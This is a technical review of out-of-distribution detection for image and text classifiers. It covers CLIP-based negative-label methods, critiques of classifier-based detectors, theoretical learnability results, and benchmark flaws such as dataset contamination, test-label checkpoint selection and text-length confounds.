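CoEvo doesn't change CLIP or require anyone to label the images. Tang and colleagues tested it with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known classes. The table's middle columns show averages over four collections of plants, scenes and textures, and the last two columns show results on OpenOOD's near-OOD images. CSP is a version of NegLabel with broader negative labels, and AdaNeg stores images but keeps its words fixed.

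| Detector | AUROC, four collections | FPR95, four collections | AUROC, near-OOD | FPR95, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.908 | 43.9% | 0.601 | 79.0% |
| NegLabel | 0.942 | 25.4% | 0.752 | 69.5% |
| CSP | 0.958 | 17.5% | 0.749 | 73.1% |
| AdaNeg | 0.967 | 18.9% | 0.767 | 67.5% |
| CoEvo | 0.980 | 10.2% | 0.754 | 64.6% |

The paper's headline figure, a 46% reduction in FPR95, is the relative drop from AdaNeg's 18.9% to CoEvo's 10.2%. That is a large improvement, but CoEvo still accepts almost two thirds of near-OOD images. Its near-OOD AUROC is slightly below the 0.760 that the softmax baseline reached on ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5 with a classifier trained on the ImageNet classes.

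The updating rule may be part of the reason. If CoEvo confidently misclassifies a fox as a dog, it stores the fox as an example of a dog and adds words unrelated to foxes. The ratio of familiar to unfamiliar inputs also matters. CoEvo accepted 5% of unfamiliar scenes when the stream had equal numbers of scenes and ImageNet photographs, and 15% when it had 100 familiar photographs for every scene. The second ratio is closer to what many gates receive, but that test had only 100 scenes.

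The table also shows that a method can improve on distant inputs while getting worse on nearby ones. CSP's broader labels cut NegLabel's FPR95 by eight percentage points on the four collections but raised it by almost four on near-OOD images. Lee, Chen and Wu (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language and Vision-Language Models for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, saw this trade-off in a pilot study and tried to avoid it by choosing the negative labels differently. For each known class, a language model writes a broader category and a description of the class's usual background. The method subtracts the background's embedding from the category's, for example to reduce the influence of "grass" on "animal", and compares candidate words with the result. With some prompt tuning, this improved AUROC by up to 2.9% and cut FPR95 by up to 12.6%, with gains on both near- and far-OOD images.

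### Asking a multimodal model for likely outliers

A model that reads both images and text can suggest what the gate is likely to confuse with a known class. In *Vision Also You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA, an open model of this type, the name and a representative photograph of each known class and asked for things that look similar. The prompt gives "gray wolf" as an example answer for a husky. CLIP then compares each new image with the known and suggested names.

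For far-OOD inputs, the photograph was a hindrance because the suggested labels stayed too close to it. Xu and colleagues therefore had the models propose a distant label, used an image generator to draw it, and showed the picture to LLaVA before asking for a final label.

In two near-OOD tests with 10 and 20 known classes, the method accepted 3.8% and 5.2% of unfamiliar images, compared with 7.0% and 6.4% when a model suggested names from text alone. CLIP accepted only 0.2% when given the true names of the unfamiliar classes, so most of the method's remaining errors came from failing to guess those names.

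Guessing outlier names gets harder with more classes. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the method's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.84, below the 0.908 that Tang and colleagues report for MCM, which uses no outlier names. On a set of bird species, LLaVA's suggestions for far-OOD images were barely better than random WordNet words, with an FPR95 of 3.9% against 4.3%. LLaVA 1.5 dates from 2023, and a current model might guess better, although replacing LLaVA with the newer Qwen2-VL made results worse on food photographs.

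### Checking a label with promptable segmentation

Segmentation models that accept a text prompt offer a more direct check. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses SAM 3, a Meta model that finds whatever object the prompt names, to check the output of an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it. If the detector labels an elephant "cow", the method prompts SAM 3 to find cows. It accepts the label if SAM 3 finds a cow with enough confidence and SAM 3's box overlaps the detector's sufficiently. Otherwise it treats the object as unfamiliar. The method needs no list of outliers, because it only checks whether the detector's own label fits.

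With a detector trained on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, a standard collection of everyday objects, SAM3-O2D2 accepted as familiar 6.6% of unfamiliar objects from another collection, MS-COCO. The best earlier method that needed no extra training accepted 25.4%. That method redraws each object as the predicted class and compares the result with the original, which takes about five times as long even in its fastest version. When familiar and unfamiliar objects could appear in the same image, SAM3-O2D2 accepted 16.2% of the unfamiliar objects and the earlier method accepted 51.2%.

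At the 95% setting, the gate diverted 5% of the objects in familiar images. The detector had made a mistake, such as choosing the wrong class, on nearly all of them (4.7% of all objects in those images). Benchmarks for unfamiliar objects count these diversions as false alarms, although a gate meant to catch misunderstandings should divert objects that the detector got wrong.

However, SAM 3 can make the same mistake as the detector. In one image, the detector labelled a pineapple "potted plant", SAM 3 also found a potted plant there, and the gate accepted the label. The check also covers only the objects that the detector reports, so it can't catch a missed object, such as an elephant that the detector overlooks.

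### Concepts the pretrained model already knows

Many of the "unfamiliar" things in these tests, like the bicycle, are probably in CLIP's training data and are missing only from the list of known classes. *OODBench* (2026) argues that the usual definition of unfamiliar, as absent from the training categories, no longer works for models trained on such broad data. Even very rare categories may be in the training data. A good result in these tests therefore shows mainly that CLIP can distinguish concepts on the list from concepts off it, when its training data covered both.

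That is useful when the task is narrow and the inputs outside it are ordinary, as when a food classifier receives photographs of cars. It is weaker evidence about things CLIP has never encountered. *Multi-Agent Cooperative Learning for Robust Vision-Language Alignment under OOD Concepts* (2026) describes a collapse in the match between images and texts for concepts absent from pretraining. In that case even the correct negative label may not help, because CLIP doesn't connect the name with the picture. Tang and colleagues expect similar trouble in fields far from CLIP's training data, such as medical imaging and remote sensing. An operator in one of these fields would need to test the gate on images from that field, including kinds of object too new or specialised for the pretrained model to have learned.

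## Can a model trained only on familiar data recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Outlier exposure and negative labels give a detector some information about what lies outside the task. Most scores computed from a classifier's outputs or representations lack this information, because the classifier was trained only on its own classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a classifier is the wrong tool for detecting unfamiliar inputs, however the score is computed.

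In their example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs receives a photograph of an airplane. An airplane looks nothing like either animal. But if the photograph contains features that the classifier uses to separate the two, it may confidently label the airplane as one of them. The argument has five premises:

1. An OOD detector should determine whether an input comes from a different source than the training data.
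2. A classifier trained only on familiar classes has no reason to learn features beyond those that separate these classes.
3. Output scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label fits. Representation scores measure how unusual the input's representation is.
4. Neither quantity settles where the input came from. An unfamiliar input can have a confident label and an ordinary representation, while a familiar one can have a doubtful label or an unusual representation.
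5. The usual improvements, such as larger models or training with outliers, leave this mismatch in place.

Li and colleagues conclude that the approach is misspecified and has no easy fix.

### Missing and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues trained a small network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) to show that a classifier may never learn the features a detector needs. The network reached 95% accuracy, but when they gave it images of dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network's representations of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats.

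An experiment with only three classes is an easy test, so the ImageNet experiments matter more. In these, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on new images of both kinds. A gate's designer could not build this oracle without knowing which unfamiliar inputs to expect, but its performance is a rough upper limit for detectors that use the same representations. The researchers call the remaining error, one minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, this error was over 5% even for the largest model they tested, a version of the vision transformer DINOv2.

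"Irreducible" is a little strong for this error. A linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries, so a detector with curved ones might do better. The figure also applies to only one layer of one network. And it leaves most of the problem unexplained, because an error of just over 5% means an AUROC just under 0.95, and the best of six standard scores fell well short of that.

Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to irrelevant features. They found the directions in which the familiar and unfamiliar representations together varied most, then kept the number of directions that gave Mahalanobis distance its best result. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four ImageNet classifiers. But the chosen directions didn't transfer to other unfamiliar data. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on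 textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using familiar data alone, but on the transformers they improved detection little or made it worse.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested 19 settings with documents, text and other data. A classifier with access to labels showing which inputs were unfamiliar could detect them with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. The results suggest that the gap varies a great deal between tasks. The classifier scored 0.985 on scanned memos, against 0.937 for Mahalanobis distance, and 0.88 on newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, against 0.60 for the best detector.

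In materials science, by contrast, the inputs may contain little signal for a detector to use. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, reports a mean AUROC of 0.54 even for classifiers trained with the correct labels. A better distance formula would probably not help here, though it could have helped with the newsgroup posts.

### Uncertainty about the label

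Li and colleagues tested both ways in which uncertainty about a label can make output scores misleading. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right. Classifiers were much less certain about these than about other familiar images, and output scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ImageNet photographs, although "striped" is not an ImageNet class, and all the output scores performed close to chance on that category.

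Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three collections of unfamiliar images, the top softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. Maximum logit, energy and entropy each averaged above 60%.

The language test is harder to interpret. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions and 83–88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset. The caption pairs come from a dataset with the same three labels as the training data, so the model could have judged them correctly. Accepting them counts as a failure only if a gate should reject inputs that differ from the training data even when the same labels still apply, which is known as covariate shift.

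### Attempts to repair the mismatch

Adding a softmax score to a Mahalanobis score helped some models on textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections. Outlier exposure improved detection for most kinds of semantic shift, but it did not help a CIFAR-10 classifier detect handwritten digits. Under covariate shift, the classifier trained with outliers was more than 10% less accurate than an ordinary one, because it had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of images. A fire camera trained this way might reject steam more often but also misread smoke filmed by a new make of camera.

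To test a "none of these" class, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network was good at assigning bottles and cans to the extra class but bad at assigning hamsters and mice to it, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be high where the training data provide little information, but Li and colleagues argue that it shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even for unfamiliar inputs. With enough photographs of cats and dogs, all plausible versions of a classifier draw the same boundary between the two classes. They then give an airplane the same label with the same confidence, so epistemic uncertainty is zero even though the classifier was never trained on airplanes. To demonstrate the problem, Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer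 that sorted images into airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the range of plausible weights narrowed, and detection of unfamiliar images worsened until it was nearly as poor as with an ordinary last layer.

This objection applies well to a single linear layer, because enough data can determine its weights completely. A deep network has many more ways to fit the same photographs. Even unlimited photographs of cats and dogs would determine only how the network responds to cats and dogs, so members of an ensemble could still disagree about airplanes, though this isn't guaranteed.

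Research on epistemic uncertainty has not settled this question. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) cites the critique but still uses OOD detection as a test. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, mutual information, the disagreement measure for ensembles, performed best of three epistemic measures, but this doesn't show that any of them measures unfamiliarity. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) ranked 15 methods by OOD detection and also by regret, roughly the part of a model's error that better knowledge would remove. On six image datasets, agreement between the two rankings ranged from −0.30 to 0.26, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A method can therefore do well on one task and poorly on the other. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) judges its own epistemic score by how well it picks out cases a classifier should leave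 to someone else.

Detection also seems to depend on where the uncertainty is measured. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) compares two ways of finding unknown objects in laser scans of streets. In one scene, an ensemble's output uncertainty missed a placard and raised a false alarm along the border between the pavement and some plants, where the correct label was unclear. Epistemic uncertainty computed from representations matched the unknown objects more closely, but was also high for some familiar objects that the model had misclassified.

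### Why density is not enough

A generative model needs no class labels, so it avoids the conflict between sorting familiar classes and detecting new ones. It estimates p(x), the density of familiar inputs at x. But the probability that x is unfamiliar also depends on how often unfamiliar sources produce inputs like x. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

p(OOD|x) / p(ID|x) = [p(x|OOD) / p(x|ID)] × [p(OOD) / p(ID)].

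Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two Gaussian distributions of variance 1, one for familiar data with mean 0 and one for unfamiliar data with mean 2. The points −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar distribution, so a density score gives them the same value. But if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, the probability that an input is unfamiliar is 0.88 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2.

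A worse model of the familiar data can therefore be a better detector. Suppose a model has the right variance but puts the mean at μ. When μ = 0, the model is exactly right, and its density separates the two sources with an AUROC of 0.86. As μ moves toward minus infinity, the model fits the familiar data less well, but its AUROC rises toward 0.92, the best possible. In the limit, the model ranks points by how far left they lie, which happens to be the correct order.

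The same thing happened with real representations. As Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance in a Mahalanobis model with one that treats all directions alike, the model fitted ImageNet less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

Testing for typicality doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose which property should be typical. For example, the origin of a high-dimensional Gaussian fails the usual typicality test, but it would pass a test based on the average of its coordinates.

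But the two-Gaussian example also shows why density is a reasonable choice when nobody knows what the unfamiliar data will look like. If that data had mean −2 instead, the exact model would still have an AUROC of 0.86, while the AUROC of the model with μ far to the left would fall to 0.08. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This requires some assumption about that distribution, which familiar training data can't provide.

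### When a learner can succeed

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied mathematically which assumptions are enough. In their setup, a learner sees n labelled examples from the familiar source and must produce a rule that classifies familiar inputs and flags unfamiliar ones. Its error is

R_α = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out,

where α is the unknown share of unfamiliar inputs. R_in is the error on familiar inputs, and R_out is the error on unfamiliar ones. The task is learnable if, as n grows, some learner's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error for every combination of sources that might occur.

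A necessary condition is that the lowest achievable R_α equals (1 − α) times the lowest R_in plus α times the lowest R_out. In other words, the best result on familiar inputs must not require a worse result on unfamiliar ones.

This condition can fail when the sources overlap. Suppose every input a gate receives is the same blurred image, which either source can produce. The best rule is to accept the image if 10% of its appearances come from the unfamiliar source, and to divert it if 90% do. The training data look the same in both situations, so the learner must use the same rule in both. Whether it always accepts or always diverts, it will be wrong 90% of the time in one of them. Fang and colleagues prove that no learner succeeds when the sources are unrestricted.

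Ruling out overlap isn't enough either, because a finite set of training photographs leaves gaps that might contain more familiar images or something new. For detectors that use the softmax or energy scores of a standard fully connected network, Fang and colleagues prove that the task is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, in which case a large enough network can learn it. Digital images meet this condition, but even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7398 possible versions, so the result gives little practical reassurance.

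Unfamiliar inputs are easier to recognise when they all stay at least some fixed distance from familiar ones. With enough training examples, every familiar input then has a close neighbour in the training set, and no unfamiliar input does. A nearest-neighbour detector can therefore approach the lowest achievable error, provided the space of inputs is bounded and closed and the familiar classes are themselves learnable. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with familiar ones, so the task may not be learnable for them. Fang and colleagues also show that, when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions in a bounded space, success depends on whether, for each familiar distribution, one rule can be almost the best possible both on familiar inputs and against every unfamiliar source that might accompany it.

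Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUROC, so ranking inputs without a threshold doesn't avoid the problem. It concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper. They showed that OOD detection can remain unlearnable when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, even if the number of examples isn't limited in advance. They also found more assumptions that make it learnable.

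| Assumption about the two sources | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| No overlap | No |
| A gap of at least a fixed size | Yes |
| No overlap, and one source has a smooth density | Yes |
| No overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes |

"Yes" means that a model can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs given enough examples, though the number needed may depend on the distribution. A convex region contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Convexity is an unrealistic assumption for raw photographs, since the average of two seldom looks like a photograph. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind.

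These theorems support only part of the case against classifier-based detectors, because they apply to any learner that sees only familiar data, including one that never trains an ordinary classifier. Li and colleagues instead blame the use of classifiers, and say that a dog should clearly be distinguishable from cars and trucks. The positive results from Fang and colleagues show only that some learner could find a suitable network, and ordinary classification training may find a different one. The team nonetheless regards these results as theoretical support for softmax, ODIN and energy scores.

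### Replies to the critique

Some researchers reject the first premise, that a detector should identify inputs from another source. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a monitor should discard wrong predictions, and that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* also proposes a different use for detectors. This answers part of the critique, because a doubtful label is a good reason to divert a familiar image if the aim is to catch errors. But it doesn't help with the airplane, because a classifier that confidently calls an airplane a cat misses both the wrong prediction and the unfamiliar input.

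The first premise also assumes a clear line between sources. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare drawing this line to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains make a heap. Some images with new labels closely resemble familiar ones in content, so they group test images by degree of shift. The line is even harder to draw for language models. Vashurin and colleagues tested the epistemic part of their method on image classifiers because they could not say what would count as OOD for a modern language model. These objections make a yes-or-no answer less meaningful, but a graded score from the same classifier could still rank an airplane as familiar.

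The second premise is right that training doesn't reward a classifier for learning features that reveal unfamiliar inputs, but the classifier may learn some anyway. Separating 1,000 classes takes many more features than separating cats from dogs, and some of them will also separate new classes from old ones. The results depend heavily on training. Krumpl and colleagues found that the match between a model and a detection method accounted for over 20% of the variation in performance, and that training methods that raise accuracy further can make detection worse.

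Li and colleagues found that scale greatly improved detection. On ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit accepted 80% of unfamiliar images with ResNet-50 and 45% with the largest DINOv2 model. But DINOv2, like CLIP, had probably seen many of the supposedly unfamiliar objects in training. Li and colleagues saw a similar improvement in models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. These gains are therefore weak evidence about models that have seen only familiar data. They also don't extend to *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a difficult benchmark built from ImageNet's own validation images. There, every supervised model and detector, including those built on a 7-billion-parameter version of DINOv3, accepted most of the unfamiliar images at the 95% setting.

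Balachandran describes his work as complementary to the critique and doesn't dispute its premises. He shows that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. One detector's AUROC rose from 0.326 to 0.911 after he removed the supposedly unfamiliar class from its training data. The gap between detectors and classifiers trained with the answers remained after he corrected such mistakes.

Another objection is that even if all five premises are true, the enterprise is not fundamentally flawed, because a detector with irreducible errors can still be worth using. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images belong to new classes. Without a detector, the classifier mislabels all 100. At the setting that accepts 95% of familiar images, a detector using the DINOv2 model accepts 45% of the new-class images, so it would stop 55 of them and also divert 45 familiar images. That may be worthwhile if someone can check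 100 images. With ResNet-50, the detector would stop only 20 new-class images and still divert 45 familiar ones.

Designers can also make the task better defined by stating which shifts they want to catch. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes detection as a hypothesis test on a single input:

H₀: x comes from P; H_A: x comes from some Q in 𝒬.

P is the familiar distribution, and 𝒬 is a set of possible unfamiliar ones. If 𝒬 can contain anything, the impossibility theorems apply. The designers of a fire camera could restrict 𝒬 to steam, fog and dust, collect examples of each, and choose the features that separate them from smoke. The gain of more than 10 points from choosing the right directions suggests how much this could help. Li and colleagues accept that a "none of these" class can work when its examples represent the unfamiliar inputs the model will receive.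 They doubt that designers can often find such examples, because in settings such as autonomous driving the unfamiliar inputs differ each time.

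## How detectors are tested and how the tests mislead

Nobody has a sample of every unfamiliar input that a gate will receive, so researchers test detectors on stand-ins. They treat one labelled dataset as familiar and one or more others, with different classes, as unfamiliar. The usual test has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the training images of the ID dataset.
2. Fit the detector on ID data only.
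3. Score new ID images and images from the OOD datasets.
4. Report how well the scores separate the two groups, as AUROC and often also as FPR95.

In OpenOOD v1.5, for example, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, with 50,000 images for training and 9,000 for testing. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The far-OOD images show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

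FPR95 has two meanings. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) uses it for the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so they use it for the share of ID inputs that a gate diverts when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two can differ widely. If one of five foreign recordings scores higher than all five English ones and the other four score lower than all five, FPR95 is 20% by the first definition and 100% by the second, while AUROC is 0.80 in both cases.

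### Faults in the test images

OpenOOD v1.5 was a response to inconsistent testing. Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. Some papers had tuned their detectors on the same OOD images they used in the final test. Others used resized images with obvious artefacts, which a detector can pick up regardless of what the image shows. OpenOOD v1.5 leaves those images out and keeps its tuning images separate from the test.

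Zhang and colleagues divided the CIFAR collections into near and far by the content of the images. For ImageNet, they used how well existing detectors did on each collection, so detectors are expected to do worse on ImageNet's near-OOD images.

A more basic fault is that many of the images meant to be unfamiliar show objects from classes the model was trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each common OOD dataset for ImageNet and counted how many contained an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

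| Collection | Images with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard (other ImageNet-21K classes) | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases an ImageNet object happens to be in the picture, such as a plate next to a table knife. Many of the "striped" texture images show zebras, which may partly explain why Li and colleagues found classifiers as confident about striped textures as about ImageNet photographs.

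Contamination makes every detector look worse, and it tends to affect good ones most. In a supposedly unfamiliar photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background with high confidence, and the test counted this as an error. The weaker ResNet-50 labelled the photograph "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the test counted as a correct rejection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 26 percentage points with the softmax score and by 33 with Mahalanobis distance.

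A flawless detector would score the familiar 41.6% of SSB-hard like any other familiar images, so its AUROC would be 0.5 on that part and 1 on the rest, or about 0.79 overall (0.416 × 0.5 + 0.584 × 1). SSB-hard is one of the two collections in OpenOOD v1.5's near-OOD test for ImageNet, so even with a perfect result on the other, the average could not exceed about 0.90. Standard detectors' near-OOD scores of around 0.76 are therefore closer to the best achievable score than they appear.

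The other collection is NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which Bitterwolf and colleagues built to replace the contaminated sets. They looked at every image themselves and kept 5,879, in 64 classes. But some other tests are still contaminated. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the "far-OOD" images in a traditional ImageNet test include a re-encoded duplicate of an ImageNet validation image.

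### New classes and new styles

A clean collection can still mislead if its images come from a different source. A detector may then respond to the camera, the cropping or the typical background, and be scored as if it had recognized new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* addresses this by taking its images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet. It excludes classes above or below an ImageNet class in the WordNet hierarchy. It also excludes all organisms, because WordNet classifies organisms inconsistently. Removing classes that people can't tell apart by eye, such as violas and violins, then took 20 hours and left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

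Newer detectors lost most of their advantage over the softmax baseline on ImageNet-OOD. On OpenImage-O, ViM had beaten the baseline, which uses the top softmax probability as its score, by 4.3 percentage points of AUROC, and a version of ASH had beaten it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM tied with the baseline, ASH was 0.3 points behind it, and the best detector in the comparison beat it by less than one point.

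A network with random weights has learned nothing, so detectors applied to it should do no better than chance, an AUROC of about 0.5. In one experiment, they did score about 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but they consistently rated blurred ImageNet photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Some of the separation in an ordinary test may therefore come from simple image statistics rather than training.

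Maximum logit's small gain on ImageNet-OOD, 0.7 points, came from ImageNet photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. Maximum logit ranked these higher than softmax did, but ranked the unfamiliar images almost exactly the same. The higher ranks raise its score on the usual test, which counts those photographs as familiar. When *ImageNet-OOD* counted them as cases to divert, softmax scored 0.869 and maximum logit 0.841.

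Zhang and colleagues also test whether detectors tolerate changes in style by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of ImageNet's classes to the test images that count as familiar. The near-OOD AUROC of the softmax score then falls from 0.760 to 0.608, and the AUROCs of most other detectors fall by more than 0.10. How serious these drops are depends on whether a gate should reject such covariate-shifted inputs.

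Even a careful result on ImageNet may not apply to other domains. Across the 17 domains in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, Mahalanobis distance did best on average but failed on ImageNet. NegLabel had the best worst-case result of any detector, but it still did badly on CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits.

### Choosing the best result with test labels

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages. If researchers compute the test AUROC of each checkpoint and report the highest, that figure overstates performance even when all the checkpoints are equally good. If ten checkpoints each have a true AUROC of 0.70, with independent measurement errors of about 0.02, the highest measured AUROC will average about 0.73.

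Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, measured how much using test labels to choose a checkpoint raises the scores of detectors of unusual graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The detectors train only on normal graphs, but the shared code of a standard benchmark kept the checkpoint with the best test AUROC. Across 12 detectors and nine datasets, this raised the average AUROC by 5.1 percentage points compared with using the last checkpoint. About half of the gain seemed to come from choosing the checkpoint and reporting its score on the same graphs. The rest remained when they chose the checkpoint on one half of the labelled test graphs and reported on the other, but a user without labelled anomalies couldn't get this gain either.

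Lu and Yan found that eight of 14 other code bases used test labels to choose the checkpoint or settings. The same two detectors led under every selection rule, but the order below them changed.

### A trained class used as "unfamiliar"

Balachandran found a different error because a detector did worse than guessing. The detector switches off groups of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens) and measures how the representation of a document changes. Its AUROC was 0.326 on a collection of scanned documents in which memos were the OOD class.

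The memos were familiar to the model because it had trained on them, and the detector's reference data included the training memos. New memos therefore looked very typical, more so than many of the other familiar documents. The test counted this as a failure. Balachandran deleted the memos, retrained the model with five different random seeds and ran the test again.

| Method | AUROC, memos in the training data | AUROC, memos removed |
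|---|---|---|
| Detector based on switching off heads | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Classifier trained with the OOD labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The last row suggested a way to find such leaks without retraining. A network learns to separate the classes it trains on, so a simple classifier that has the labels can pick out a leaked class almost perfectly, while detectors fitted to the contaminated reference data miss it because they treat it as normal. Balachandran's rule flags a test if the classifier reaches an AUROC of at least 0.95 and the better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours stays below 0.65. The detectors can also miss a truly new class, but then the classifier often falls short too, as it did on the newsgroup posts about Mac hardware.

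He checked the rule on 52 settings, using two kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In 20 settings, he deliberately leaked a class or group of classes into the detector's reference data. Another 20 used the same networks and classes without the leak, and the last 12 used images from a different dataset. The rule caught 18 of the 20 leaks and wrongly flagged one of the 32 clean settings. Both missed leaks involved cats, which the detectors scored as somewhat unusual even when the reference data included cats. The false alarm was a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, a pair that is hard to separate even without a leak.

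These figures make the rule look a little more dependable than it is. The 52 settings share only four trained networks. On the original memos, the rule caught the leak in only two of five runs when Balachandran applied it to the model's ordinary representations, as he recommends. The comparison behind the rule is stronger evidence. Removing the suspect class from the reference data, with the network unchanged, raised the better detector's AUROC from 0.25–0.78 to 0.81–1.00. An auditor who suspects a leak can run the same comparison with little effort.

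Balachandran also applied the rule to 24 standard pairs of image datasets. The rule flagged only the hard CIFAR pair, so this leak does not seem to affect the usual image tests. The leak is most likely when someone splits a single dataset to get a difficult near-OOD test.

Such splits can produce scores below 0.5 even without a leak. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) held out each CIFAR-10 class in turn and fitted three simple detectors to the raw pixels of the other nine. On average, 43% of the held-out classes scored below 0.5, because their images lay among those of the other classes. Reversing the score wouldn't solve this, for the same reason as with image likelihoods. Raw pixels are a poor representation, so better features should reduce the overlap. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of simple clothing pictures, only 3% of the results were below 0.5.

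### Text length

Differences between the two groups that are irrelevant to the task, such as the length of a text, can also inflate a result. If spam messages are mostly longer than ordinary ones, a score that merely rises with length will seem to detect spam.

In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested whether text length affected scores that track a text's representation through the layers of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. To match the groups for length, he sorted the texts into bins by number of tokens and drew equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each bin. After this matching, one score, based on how widely the token representations spread and how far they shift between layers, fell from an AUROC of 0.919 to 0.530 on spam and from 0.836 to 0.455 on jailbreak attempts.

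Length can also hide a signal. Another score rose from 0.528 to 0.805 on spam after matching for length. But the matched figures cover a narrower population, with only 30% of the spam data remaining in the main trajectory analysis, because each bin had to contain both kinds of message.

Size plays the same role for graphs. When Lu and Yan altered the structure of graphs while controlling for size, most of the 12 detectors missed many changes that simple counts of small patterns detected.

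### Why a distance score can rank backwards

Saghir found a second problem after matching for length. He summarised each trajectory in nine numbers, such as how sharply the representation changes direction between layers. On new hate-speech data, a linear classifier trained with labels reached an AUROC of 0.644 using these numbers, while Mahalanobis distance from normal texts, computed from the same numbers, reached only 0.444. The numbers contained some information about hate speech, but the distance score rated a hate-speech text as closer to normal than a normal text more often than not.

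The explanation begins with a short identity. Let μ be the centre of the reference data, and take a group of inputs z with mean ν and variance v. Since z − μ = (z − ν) + (ν − μ),

E[(z − μ)²] = E[(z − ν)²] + 2(ν − μ)E[z − ν] + (ν − μ)².

The first term on the right is v. The middle term is zero, because deviations from a group's own mean average out. This leaves

mean squared distance = (ν − μ)² + v.

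A group can therefore be far from the reference on average because its centre is displaced or because its members are widely spread. The same is true of squared Mahalanobis distance when there are several features, with displacement and spread both measured relative to the reference covariance.

Suppose inputs have one feature and the reference centre is at 0. Familiar inputs have mean 0 and variance 4, so their mean squared distance from the centre is 0 + 4 = 4. Unfamiliar inputs have mean 1 and variance 1, so their mean squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The unfamiliar inputs are closer to the centre on average, even though their mean is farther from it, because they vary less.
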